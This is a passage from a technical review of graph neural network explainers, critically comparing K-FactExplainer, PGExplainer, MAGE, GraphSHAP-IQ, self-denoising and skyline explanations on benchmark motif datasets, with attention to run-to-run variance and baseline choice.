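The BA-Community results are harder to reconcile with their reading. At k = 60, explanations of the wide network score 0.897, well below the narrow network's 0.952. If width removed a loss that factors can only partly offset, the wide network should score at least as high. The narrow network's improvement is also a problem for that reading, because the sixty factors and the gate work from the same 20-number embeddings as the single factor, so the information they used to reach 0.952 was already there. With one factor, the AUC was 0.150 short of a perfect score, and missing information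 can account for at most 0.048 of that.

Widening the GNN also affects more than aggregation. Each factor's input grows from 60 numbers to 240, which may make the factor harder to train. A wider GNN may also rely on different parts of the graph, in which case a faithful explanation would match the planted motif less well.

The difference between the two networks may also be due to chance. Huang and colleagues followed the set-up of earlier experiments. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, a later paper that Luo co-wrote, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out that those experiments trained one GNN with a fixed seed and repeated only the explainer's training. When Chen and colleagues also retrained the GNN for each of ten seeds, PGExplainer's AUC on BA-2motifs averaged 0.672 with a standard deviation of 0.326. The standard deviation was far smaller on some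 other datasets, including 0.031 on one set of molecules, and they did not test BA-Community or Tree-Circles. Still, a gap of 0.055 between two widths is weak evidence without several networks of each width.

Published scores for a single scoring network vary just as widely. Huang and colleagues give PGExplainer 0.760 on Tree-Circles, while *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives it 0.574. That difference is larger than the whole effect of width. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trained GNNs to be easier to explain, and PGExplainer then scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same dataset. The GNN's training can therefore matter as much as its width or the number of factors.

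### Does a wider network lose less?

Some collisions remain however wide the layer is. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, write a layer of a graph convolutional network as σ(ÂHW), where H contains the nodes' current features, Â takes their weighted average over neighbours, W is a learned matrix, and σ is any non-linear function. Because matrix products can be regrouped, ÂHW is the same whether the network averages before or after multiplying by W. If two neighbourhoods have the same average of 2, widening the first layer from 20 to 80 turns that 2 into 80 numbers instead of 20, but both neighbourhoods still get the same 80 numbers.

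A similar problem affects sums. ReLU, a common non-linear function, replaces negative numbers with 0. If a layer encodes each value x as ReLU(wx), the values 1 and 3 give the same total as 2 and 2 for every weight w, so using more weights can't separate the two pairs. Adding a constant before the ReLU can. For example, ReLU(x − 2) gives a total of 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

Width can help from the second layer onwards, when each neighbour's embedding is already a non-linear function of its features. In *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs via a Finite Witness Theorem*, Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) counted how often GNNs failed to match the WL test on 600 graphs. ReLU networks with one number per node failed on 17 graphs, those with ten on 7, those with fifty on 5 and those with a hundred on none. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh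 never failed, even with one number per node. At these rates, going from 20 to 80 numbers would fix the failures on only a few graphs, though Huang and colleagues used different graphs.

The case for wider embeddings is stronger when features are continuous, as in BA-Community. Amir and colleagues note that a sum needs at least n × d numbers to distinguish all neighbourhoods of up to n nodes with d continuous features each. The GNNs that Luo and colleagues built take ten features per node, and nodes in BA-Community have about six neighbours on average, so the minimum for an average neighbourhood is about 60 numbers. An embedding of size 20 is too small, but one of size 80 is above the minimum. However, the features in BA-Community are random draws that only help to show which community a node belongs to, so a network can lose their exact values and still detect the houses.

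### Missing information or poor use of it?

An embedding can contain information that an explainer fails to use. Amir and colleagues proved that sum-based aggregation always leaves some different neighbourhoods disproportionately close together, even when it keeps them all distinct. With the encoding (x, x²), the values 1 and 3 sum to (4, 10), and the values 2 and 2 sum to (4, 8). Changing the first pair to 1.9 and 2.1 gives (4, 8.02). Its features then differ from 2 and 2 by a tenth as much as before, but its embedding differs by only a hundredth as much. A small scoring network could easily treat such close embeddings as identical, and several factors might distinguish them better.

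On Tree-Circles, the narrow embeddings probably contain most of what an explainer needs. The labels separate ring nodes from tree nodes, and Luo and colleagues' GNN, with 20 numbers per node, classified 99% of the test nodes correctly. Its last step is a single linear layer that computes each node's label from its embedding. An edge is part of a ring when both its end nodes are, so one could score edges by checking whether the GNN labels both ends "ring". If errors are independent and equally common in both classes, this would give an AUC of about 0.99, compared with 0.778 for sixty factors.

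Luo and colleagues' explainer recomputes the embeddings on only the part of the graph within three steps of the node it explains. Nodes near the border of that part are missing some of their neighbours, so their embeddings are less reliable. Cutting the graph causes this loss of information, so neither a wider network nor a better aggregation function would prevent it.

A supervised probe would settle the matter more directly. Researchers would freeze the narrow GNN and train a separate network on the correct motifs, which they know for synthetic graphs. They would give this probe the same inputs as one factor and test it on held-out nodes. If the probe scored about 0.99 on Tree-Circles, the information would be present and the explainer's training would be failing to use it. If even a large probe scored only about 0.76, the information would probably be missing from those inputs. Giving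 a second probe the embeddings of all the nodes would show how much the gate could add.

The same test should cover several GNNs of each width. It should also change the aggregation function while keeping the width at 20, for example by replacing a mean with an encoded sum, because changing the width alters much else. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) noted that aggregation directly affects the quality of explanations and that few studies had examined how. A last test would compare K-FactExplainer with constant gate weights to one scoring network with as many parameters. Both would have the same information, so any difference between them would come from how well they use it.

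## Do several factors give better explanations in experiments?

Huang and colleagues found that K-FactExplainer ranked motif edges better than PGExplainer on all six datasets they tested. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from having several factors. Their tables give different sizes for the improvement, and averaging several imperfect masks can improve a ranking even if the masks don't represent different motifs.

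### The main comparison

The tests covered MUTAG, BA-2motifs, BA-Community and Tree-Circles, plus two more node-classification tasks, BA-Shapes (a Barabási–Albert graph with houses attached) and Tree-Grid (a tree with small grids attached). For each dataset, Huang and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN with a hidden size of 20. They repeated each experiment ten times with random starting parameters and averaged the AUCs.

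| Dataset | PGExplainer | K-FactExplainer | RG-Explainer | DEGREE | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.882 |
| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.750 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.787 | 0.902 | 0.905 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.770 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.667 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.566 | 0.821 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.717 |
| MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.915 | 0.873 | 0.773 | 0.783 |

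RG-Explainer starts from a single node and uses reinforcement learning to decide which nodes to add. DEGREE traces the GNN's computation to find how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The gradient method scores an edge by how much the GNN's loss changes when that edge changes.

K-FactExplainer clearly leads on BA-Community, BA-2motifs and MUTAG. On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer was already almost perfect. But RG-Explainer and DEGREE beat K-FactExplainer by more than 0.15 on Tree-Grid, and plain gradients, which need no trained explainer, beat it by 0.126 on Tree-Circles. RG-Explainer's small lead on Tree-Circles means little because its scores there had a standard deviation of 0.099.

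K-FactExplainer's average lead of 0.072 over PGExplainer on MUTAG could also easily be chance. PGExplainer's ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.162, so their average has a standard error of 0.162/√10, or about 0.05, and the lead is only 1.4 times that.

A single bad run could account for most of the gap. If PGExplainer scored 0.894 in nine runs and 0.382 in the tenth, its average would be 0.843 and its standard deviation 0.162, as in the published table. K-FactExplainer's standard deviation was only 0.010, so its main advantage on MUTAG may be that it avoids bad runs. That would still be useful, since someone who trains an explainer once, without knowing the correct motifs, can't tell whether the run went badly.

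### Changing the number of factors

Huang and colleagues also varied k, the number of factors, from 1 to 60. The last column repeats K-FactExplainer's score from the main comparison.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 60 | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.974 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
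| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.566 | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.821 |
| MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.769 | 0.895 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.915 |

With one factor, K-FactExplainer should behave almost exactly like PGExplainer, but it scored 0.074 lower on MUTAG. This gap is as large as the published improvement over PGExplainer, though scores vary so much between runs that the gap may also be due to chance.

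On Tree-Grid, K-FactExplainer with one factor (k = 1) scored 0.032 higher than PGExplainer, which is about a third of its published gain on that dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since both standard deviations were about 0.01, so something other than the number of factors must differ between the two methods. It could be the training loss, since Huang and colleagues describe minimising only the cross-entropy, while PGExplainer also penalises the size and entropy of the mask.

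The version with k = 1 is therefore a better baseline for judging the extra factors. Compared with it, using sixty factors raises the score by 0.146 on MUTAG, about four standard errors, and by 0.102 on BA-Community, nearly seven standard errors. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, at least for the GNNs that Huang and colleagues explained. The gains on the other datasets are at most 0.059. On Tree-Grid, the whole gain appears between k = 20, which scored 0.704, and k = 60.

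Theorem 2 predicts the gain on MUTAG, because a molecule can contain several motifs. BA-Community has only one kind of motif, so Huang and colleagues attribute its gain to aggregation loss. Their experiment with wider embeddings only partly supports this explanation.

The results on BA-2motifs are the most puzzling. None of the seven values of k gave a score above 0.588, yet the main comparison reports 0.821. The standard deviations also differ, ranging from 0.030 to 0.044 when k varies, whereas the main comparison gives 0.005. PGExplainer scores 0.566 in both tables, so extra factors improve on it by either 0.022 or 0.255, depending on which table is right.

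Huang and colleagues say that they selected k by hand for the main comparison, but they don't list the values or explain the discrepancy. If they picked whichever k gave the highest AUC, they used the correct motifs to tune the explainer, which a user with new data couldn't do. However, given the spread between runs on BA-2motifs, taking the best of seven values would add only about 0.016 on average if k made no difference, which is too little to account for an increase of 0.233.

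A value of k above 60, a different GNN, or a misprint could each explain the higher score. The results contain at least one misprint, a standard deviation of 0.570 for k = 2 on Tree-Grid. Ten AUCs that average 0.707 can't vary that much, since each lies between 0 and 1. The lower figure for BA-2motifs is also easier to reconcile with Theorem 2. Each BA-2motifs graph contains one motif, so a local explainer has no second motif to leave out.

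The tests provide little evidence about the bootstrapping procedure for estimating k. On MUTAG, the estimate was 60, which was also the largest value tested, and ten factors did just as well as 60. Huang and colleagues point out that keeping k at or below the estimate gives the best performance, but this restriction excluded none of the values they tried.

### How much depends on the baseline?

Published scores for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs vary more than K-FactExplainer's largest claimed gain. Luo and colleagues reported 0.926 when they introduced the method, *MixupExplainer* reported 0.679, and Huang and colleagues reported 0.566. Huang and colleagues report 0.821 for K-FactExplainer, which is below PGExplainer's original score, so a reader using that score as the baseline would conclude that the extra factors made the explanations worse.

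These scores could all be accurate but come from different GNNs. Chen, Ni and colleagues found that PGExplainer's AUC on this dataset varies widely when the GNN is retrained. Huang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.004 for PGExplainer, but this shows only that repeated runs in their own set-up agreed closely.

*MixupExplainer* also shows that an explainer can improve this much without extra factors. Attaching each explanation to part of another graph raised PGExplainer's AUC by 0.241, close to the 0.255 gain in Huang and colleagues' main comparison. The baseline's weak performance on BA-2motifs may therefore depend more on how the GNN responds to fragments than on how many masks the explainer computes.

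A replication by another group would help, but independent tests of K-FactExplainer are hard to find. In the main experiments of *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with ten others, including PGExplainer and several newer methods that train an explainer in advance, but not K-FactExplainer.

Their results reveal a weakness in PGExplainer that K-FactExplainer may share. They tested explainers on data that differed from the training data, including a version of Cora, a network of scientific publications, in which the number of neighbours per node had shifted. Keeping only PGExplainer's explanation changed the predicted label in 50% of cases, compared with 14% for GNNExplainer, although both kept just under a quarter of the edges. GNNExplainer has an advantage here because it fits a new mask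 to every graph. K-FactExplainer, like PGExplainer, relies on what it learned from the training data, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it on shifted data.

### Would any average of several masks do as well?

Huang and colleagues attribute the gains on MUTAG and BA-Community to the extra factors reducing locality and aggregation losses. A simpler explanation is that each factor makes random errors, and averaging may instead produce the gains by cancelling some of them. Suppose three masks all score a motif edge at 0.8, while an irrelevant edge gets 0.95 from the first mask, 0.3 from the second and 0.1 from the third. The first mask ranks the irrelevant edge higher, but the averages of 0.8 and 0.45 put the two edges in the right order, even if none of the masks represents a separate reason for the prediction.

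A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Assume that every edge's score is its correct value plus a random error, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that all motif edges share one correct value and all other edges a lower one. The AUC then depends only on the gap between these two values relative to the size of the errors. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all the masks, averaging k masks multiplies the error variance by

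ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

The next table starts from the AUC of one factor on MUTAG, 0.769, and compares the published scores with what averaging alone would give.

| Masks averaged | Independent errors | A quarter of the error variance shared | K-FactExplainer on MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.801 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0.851 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.892 |
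| 10 | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.915 |

The share of one quarter is an assumption, and the starting score of 0.769 is uncertain by about 0.04. Even so, averaging alone can produce a curve much like the published one, which rises quickly and then levels off. Averaging would also explain why the standard deviation on MUTAG fell from 0.119 with one factor to 0.010 with sixty.

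The results across datasets broadly fit this account. With one factor, scores varied most between runs on MUTAG and BA-Community, where extra factors helped most. On BA-Shapes they didn't vary at all, and there was nothing to gain. BA-2motifs is an exception. Its scores varied nearly as much as those on BA-Community, but extra factors hardly helped. This may be because all the factors make the same mistakes there, so averaging cancels few of them.

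Repeated runs of the older explainers also disagree about individual edges. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) compared the top six edges from five runs on Tree-Grid by counting the differences between each pair of edge sets. The average distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. Training the explainers to also match the embeddings of the original graph reduced these distances to 2.13 and 0.13. PGExplainer's runs already agreed fairly well on this dataset, so averaging would have had less to correct. This may be why most values of k made no difference there.

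### Redundant edges and ensembles

In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why self-interpretable GNNs trained from different random seeds explain the same prediction differently. They traced this disagreement to redundancy. When training penalises large explanations only weakly, a network can give high scores to edges it doesn't need, and different networks pick different unnecessary edges. Redundancy proved hard to eliminate, but combining the explanations of several networks, which they call an explanation ensemble, reduced the harm.

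K-FactExplainer could benefit in the same way. Its loss has no size penalty, so each factor can mark unnecessary edges. If the factors start from different random parameters and mark different unnecessary edges, their average will rank those edges lower. However, an ensemble trains its members separately, while K-FactExplainer trains all its factors together through one loss, so the comparison is inexact.

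The gains from ensembles can be large. In a follow-up paper, *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make a single network's explanations more stable. A summary of that paper on Papernotes also gives results for ensembles of SMGNN, the self-interpretable network with a size penalty. On the Benzene molecule dataset, the ensemble raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.914 and roughly halved the disagreement between seeds. These figures are second-hand. The AUC gain of 0.070 is close to K-FactExplainer's lead of 0.072 over PGExplainer on MUTAG, and the ensemble needed neither a gate nor factors for different motifs.

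The GNNs in an ensemble of this kind may make the same prediction for different reasons, so the combined mask may not describe how any one of them works. K-FactExplainer avoids this problem because its factors all explain the same frozen GNN. Disagreement between the factors can't come from differences between GNNs, so it is more reasonable to treat it as error.

### Reducing the noise in a single mask

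Explanations can also improve without several networks or several factors. Tai and colleagues' self-consistency method starts with a trained self-interpretable GNN and freezes its encoder. It runs the network on a graph to get one explanation, then on that explanation to get a second. Further training penalises the difference between the two sets of edge scores. If the first explanation contains what the prediction depends on, the second should look the same.

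On Benzene, this raised SMGNN's AUC from 0.844 to 0.901 and GSAT's from 0.907 to 0.928. On molecules labelled for mutagenicity, where both networks already scored above 0.98, the gains were less than 0.005.

Consistency alone doesn't make an explanation useful. The graph attention network (GAT) has no penalty on explanation size, and after self-consistency training on the mutagenicity molecules, its average edge weight was 0.9999 and its AUC had fallen from 0.917 to 0.818. A network that keeps nearly every edge gives consistent explanations, but users learn almost nothing from them. With a size penalty added, the AUC was 0.983.

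In May 2026, Tai and colleagues introduced self-denoising, which uses the same comparison but needs no further training of the explainer. If an edge scores m₁ on the first run and m₂ on the second, its corrected score is

max(0, (1 − η × |m₁ − m₂|) × m₁)

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose η = 1. An edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 ends up with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while an edge that scores 0.7 both times keeps its 0.7. The stable edge now ranks higher. This helps when irrelevant edges change more than motif edges, as Tai and colleagues found on their benchmarks. If η is too large, the correction also pushes down motif edges whose scores vary slightly.

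They tested self-denoising on four self-interpretable networks and four datasets. With GIN, a GNN that sums the messages from each node's neighbours, the AUC rose in all 16 combinations.

| Network | Benzene, before | Benzene, after | Mutagenicity, before | Mutagenicity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| CAL | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.964 | 0.969 |
| SMGNN | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
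| GSAT | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

The largest gain was 0.039, for GAT on Benzene. On BA-2motifs, where every network already scored above 0.98, no gain exceeded 0.002. Results with two other types of GNN were similar, though GSAT's AUC on BA-2motifs fell very slightly with both.

Self-denoising added 4–6% to the running time, compared with about 400% for an ensemble of five networks. Applying self-denoising before an ensemble gave better results than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to remove partly different errors. For instance, one network can give an edge the same wrong score twice, while another network gives it a different score.

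None of these experiments used K-FactExplainer, and self-interpretable networks differ from post-hoc explainers. But the experiments show that removing errors from a mask can raise the AUC by several hundredths without adding explanation factors. A higher AUC for K-FactExplainer is therefore weak evidence that its factors capture different motifs.

Even if averaging explains most of the method's success, the method could still be worthwhile as an ensemble, because extra factors add little running time. But there would then be little reason to expect any single factor to make sense to a user.

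### Four motifs

Huang and colleagues also built a dataset, BA-4motifs, to test locality loss more directly. It contains 1,000 graphs, each made by adding motifs to a Barabási–Albert graph. Two of the four motifs belong to each of the two labels.

Besides the AUC, they measured how well each explanation covered a single motif. They took the r highest-ranked edges, where r is the number of edges in the largest motif, and counted how many belonged to each motif present. The coverage rate is the highest of these counts divided by r. For example, if r is 5 and the top five edges include three from motif A and two from motif B, the coverage rate is 3/5.

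| Explainer | Coverage rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 1 | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 3 | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Going from one factor to three raised coverage by 0.270 but the AUC by only 0.028. The gains can differ this much because coverage improves when the top edges come from one motif instead of a mixture, while the AUC counts edges of either motif as correct. I would expect this result if the gate had learned to favour one motif in each graph, in line with Theorem 2. The baseline is also more convincing than on MUTAG because PGExplainer and K-FactExplainer with one factor score almost the same, as expected from their designs.

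This is the best experimental evidence that the factors do more than cancel each other's errors, but it isn't conclusive. Averaging could also move a few more motif edges into the top r, which would raise coverage a lot and the AUC only a little. Huang and colleagues give no standard deviations for this test, and they stop at three factors although the dataset has four motifs. They also don't compare the factors with an equally weighted average of three separately trained PGExplainers, which would have no gate. If that average also covered about 70% of a motif, the gate would not be needed to explain the improvement.

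## How do explainers that return several separate parts work?

K-FactExplainer shows the user one averaged mask, however many factors it computes. Other explainers keep their parts separate and return, depending on the method, a list of motifs, a score for how two parts of the graph interact, several alternative subgraphs, or a logical rule.

### Why one connected piece can fall short

SubgraphX returns a single connected subgraph. *SAME* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a graph where this fails because the correct explanation has two parts, linked only by an unimportant node. A connected explanation has to include that node to reach both parts. If the explanation is limited to the number of nodes in the two parts combined, it must then leave out an important node.

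The SAME explainer runs two searches. The first starts from single nodes and grows connected pieces, one neighbouring node at a time. The second tries combinations of these pieces and returns the combination with the highest importance. SAME measures importance with the Shapley value from game theory, which treats parts of the graph as players and averages how much a player adds to the model's output across the groups it could join.

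Ye and colleagues report that SAME improved fidelity over the previous best by 7% on MUTAG and 11% on BA-2motifs. But SAME chooses a combination of pieces by its joint score, which doesn't show how much each piece contributes.

### Finding nodes that work together

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues introduced MAGE in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*. MAGE first measures which nodes work together and then groups them into motifs. For two nodes i and j, the basic interaction is

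f(ij) − f(i) − f(j) + f(empty)

where f(ij) is the GNN's output on a graph that contains only i and j. Suppose a GNN's score for "mutagenic" is 0 for an empty graph, 0.1 for a nitrogen atom alone, 0.1 for an oxygen atom alone and 0.8 for the two together. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, so most of the score depends on having both atoms.

Two nodes alone often reveal little, because a motif of five nodes may have no effect until it is complete. MAGE therefore measures each interaction in many contexts:

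1. It puts the nodes in a random order.
2. For each pair i and j, it takes the set T of all nodes that come before both, and computes f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T).
3. It repeats this for 200 random orders and averages the results for each pair.

For example, if T contains all of motif A except nodes i and j, only adding both completes the motif, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

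A random set of nodes often forms disconnected fragments, unlike the graphs the GNN saw in training. MAGE runs the GNN on each connected fragment separately and adds the outputs. This also helps when a graph contains alternative motifs. Under the rule "A or B", suppose T contains all of B and all of A except i and j. Running the GNN on the whole set at once would give an interaction between i and j of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, because B alone is enough for the label. If A and B are in separate fragments, MAGE gets 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the nodes of A still count as a group.

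Bui and colleagues proved that their way of scoring interactions is the only one that satisfies five conditions. One condition is that, in a connected graph, the scores of all single nodes and pairs add up to the GNN's output on the graph minus its output on an empty graph.

The next step is to search for motifs. The user sets a maximum number of motifs, m, and a maximum total number of nodes, M. Within these limits, an optimisation program looks for connected groups that share no nodes. It adds up the interactions within each group and maximises the sum of the absolute values of these totals. It can leave some groups empty and so return fewer than m motifs.

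In MAGE, a setting τ controls whether negative interactions count. In one test, Bui and colleagues used a GNN that had to label a graph "house" or "grid". The graph contained a grid, and they added a five-node ring, which resembles part of a house. With τ = 1, which counts only positive interactions, MAGE marked the grid. With τ = 0.5, which weights both signs equally, it marked the grid and the ring, showing the user evidence both for and against the prediction.

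### How well MAGE separates motifs

Bui and colleagues tested MAGE on graphs with several motifs. A graph in the house-or-grid dataset has the label 1 if it contains a house or a three-by-three grid, while a graph in the house-and-grid dataset must contain both. The correct motifs are NO₂ and NH₂ in Mutagenic, a set of 2,951 molecules, and rings of six carbon atoms in Benzene.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well an explainer's grouping of nodes matches the true motifs. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. If an explainer doesn't return separate motifs, Bui and colleagues count each connected piece of its explanation as a separate motif.

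The table compares MAGE with SAME and seven other explainers on two types of GNN, GIN and GCN. One of them, GradCAM, uses gradients inside the GNN to give each part of the graph a single importance score.

| Graphs | GNN | MAGE, AMI | SAME, AMI | GradCAM, AMI | MAGE, AUC | GradCAM, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| house or grid | GIN | 0.998 | 0.606 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| house and grid | GIN | 0.998 | 0.497 | 0.825 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
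| Mutagenic | GIN | 1.000 | 0.480 | −0.001 | 1.000 | 0.514 |
| Benzene | GIN | 0.917 | 0.617 | 0.789 | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| house or grid | GCN | 0.999 | 0.631 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| house and grid | GCN | 0.675 | 0.528 | 0.570 | 0.879 | 0.776 |
| Mutagenic | GCN | 0.987 | 0.787 | 0.423 | 0.993 | 0.887 |
| Benzene | GCN | 0.584 | 0.109 | 0.669 | 0.784 | 0.928 |

With GIN, MAGE recovers the motifs almost perfectly on three of the four datasets. It is less reliable with GCN, where it misses much of the grouping on house-and-grid and performs worse than GradCAM on Benzene.

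GradCAM's results show that a single importance map can be enough to find several motifs. On house-or-grid, its AUC is nearly as high as MAGE's, and splitting its explanation into connected pieces recovers most of the grouping. On Mutagenic, its ranking is close to chance with GIN, but its AUC rises to 0.887 with GCN, so the failure with GIN can't come only from having one map.

All these scores depend on information a user wouldn't have, because Bui and colleagues set the number of motifs and the total number of nodes from the correct explanations, for both MAGE and the other explainers. With τ = 1, adding a node never lowers a group's total, so setting the node limit M too high could let in irrelevant nodes. Under the rule "A and B", nodes in different motifs also interact positively, so the extra nodes could link A and B into one group.

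The comparison didn't include K-FactExplainer, which extends PGExplainer. PGExplainer's own results vary too much to suggest how K-FactExplainer would have done. With default settings, PGExplainer's AUC on Mutagenic was 0.573 for GIN and 0.949 for GCN. On house-or-grid with GIN it was 0.002, which means PGExplainer separated motif edges from other edges almost perfectly but gave the motif edges the lower scores.

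MAGE's success comes more from its interaction scores than from its search. When Bui and colleagues applied the same search to GNNExplainer's edge scores, the AMI rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on Benzene but fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on Mutagenic. GNNExplainer gives each edge a single score, which doesn't show which edges belong together, and searching for groups can't recover that information.

### Do the motifs combine as "or", "and" or a sum?

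If a graph contains both a house and a grid, the correct list of motifs is the same whether the rule is "or" or "and". With GIN, MAGE returns nearly perfect lists for both datasets, so a user can't determine from the list alone which rule applies.

Applying the interaction formula to whole motifs supplies the missing information. For the earlier classifiers, f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(empty) gives:

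| Classifier | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "A and B" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| sum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) interprets the sign the same way. A negative interaction means that the parts are redundant, and a positive one means that they have an effect together that neither has alone.

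Separate importance scores can't distinguish "or" from "and". The Shapley value of A is the average of what A adds to an empty graph and what it adds to B. This is (1 + 0)/2 under "or" and (0 + 1)/2 under "and", so A and B each score one half in both cases.

The interaction alone doesn't show how the classifier uses A and B, because it is 0 both when the classifier adds their contributions and when it ignores B. A user also needs to know what each motif contributes alone. Under "or", A and B contribute 1 each and their interaction is −1, which gives the correct total of 1 when both are present. Under "and", each contributes 0 and the interaction is +1. With these numbers and the output for neither motif, a user can reconstruct the whole truth table.

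MAGE's table of interactions already includes pairs with one node in A and the other in B, but its search counts only pairs within a group. With ideal classifiers, the interactions between A and B are never positive under "or", never negative under "and", and always 0 for a sum. Adding them up would show how the motifs combine without running the GNN again. Alternatively, a user who has the two motifs can fill in one row of the table above with four runs of the GNN.

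### Exact interactions and distant motifs

MAGE estimates interactions from random samples, while GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, computes them exactly. To remove a node, GraphSHAP-IQ replaces the node's features with the average over the graph and keeps its edges, so the GNN still receives a graph of the usual shape. A graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ combinations of kept and removed nodes, but GraphSHAP-IQ can skip most of them if the readout and output layer are linear.

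With a linear readout, the GNN's score is a sum of contributions from the node embeddings, each of which reaches only ℓ steps in a GNN with ℓ layers. A group of nodes can therefore interact only if some node has the whole group within ℓ steps. GraphSHAP-IQ works as follows:

1. For each node, it lists every possible group of nodes within ℓ steps.
2. It runs the GNN once for each distinct group, with all other nodes masked.
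3. It calculates what each group contributes beyond its smaller subgroups.
4. It combines these contributions into interactions up to the size the user wants to see.

For one mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, this took 7,693 runs instead of about a billion. The interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more to the prediction than the nitrogen atoms alone. In another molecule, the largest positive interaction involved all six carbons of a benzene ring. At this level, a motif is itself a logical "and", because its atoms count only when they occur together.

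The same mathematics limits what we can learn from interactions about distant motifs. If A and B are more than 2ℓ steps apart, no node has parts of both within ℓ steps, so their interaction is 0. For example, two nitrogen atoms attached to opposite carbons of a benzene ring are five bonds apart, so their interaction is 0 in a two-layer GNN with a linear readout.

Such a GNN can still follow either rule. Suppose it predicts the label 1 when its score is above 0:

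| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B" | −2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| "A and B" | −6 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Each motif adds 4 to the score under both the "or" rule and the "and" rule, and only the starting score differs. An explanation that shows the contributions and interactions but leaves out the starting score would therefore be identical for both rules.

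The difference between "or" and "and" reappears if the user works with probabilities instead of scores. The sigmoid function turns the scores in the "or" row into 0.119, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.998, which gives an interaction of −0.645, compared with +0.645 for "and". Muschalik and colleagues use scores because contributions add up naturally on that scale, but labels or probabilities are better for testing whether either motif alone is enough.

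Not every GNN has a linear readout. Muschalik and colleagues also trained a two-layer GCN on mutagenicity data with a small neural network as its readout. It was about as accurate as the linear version, but it produced interactions between nodes too far apart for any single node to receive information from all of them. GraphSHAP-IQ's shortcut is not exact for such a model. The researchers warn that SAME, MAGE and several other explainers also implicitly treat these distant interactions as negligible.

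### Sets of subgraphs that make different trade-offs

A good explanation should be small, preserve the prediction when it is the model's only input, and change the prediction when it is removed from the graph. These aims can conflict, so *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that returns several subgraphs instead of one compromise.

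One subgraph dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A skyline explanation is a set of subgraphs that no other subgraph dominates. Suppose there are four candidates, and higher scores are better:

| Subgraph | Changes the prediction when removed | Preserves it when shown alone | Small size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
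| R | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

P dominates R, but P, Q and S don't dominate one another, so these three form the skyline. A method that maximised the average of the three scores would return only S.

Because a skyline can be very large, the user chooses a limit k. The method then looks for up to k subgraphs that together dominate as many others as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard with three measures, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Qiu and colleagues approximate it by "onion peeling". To explain the label of one node in a GNN with L layers, the algorithm does the following:

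1. It starts with everything within L steps of the node.
2. It removes edges one at a time, beginning with those furthest from the node.
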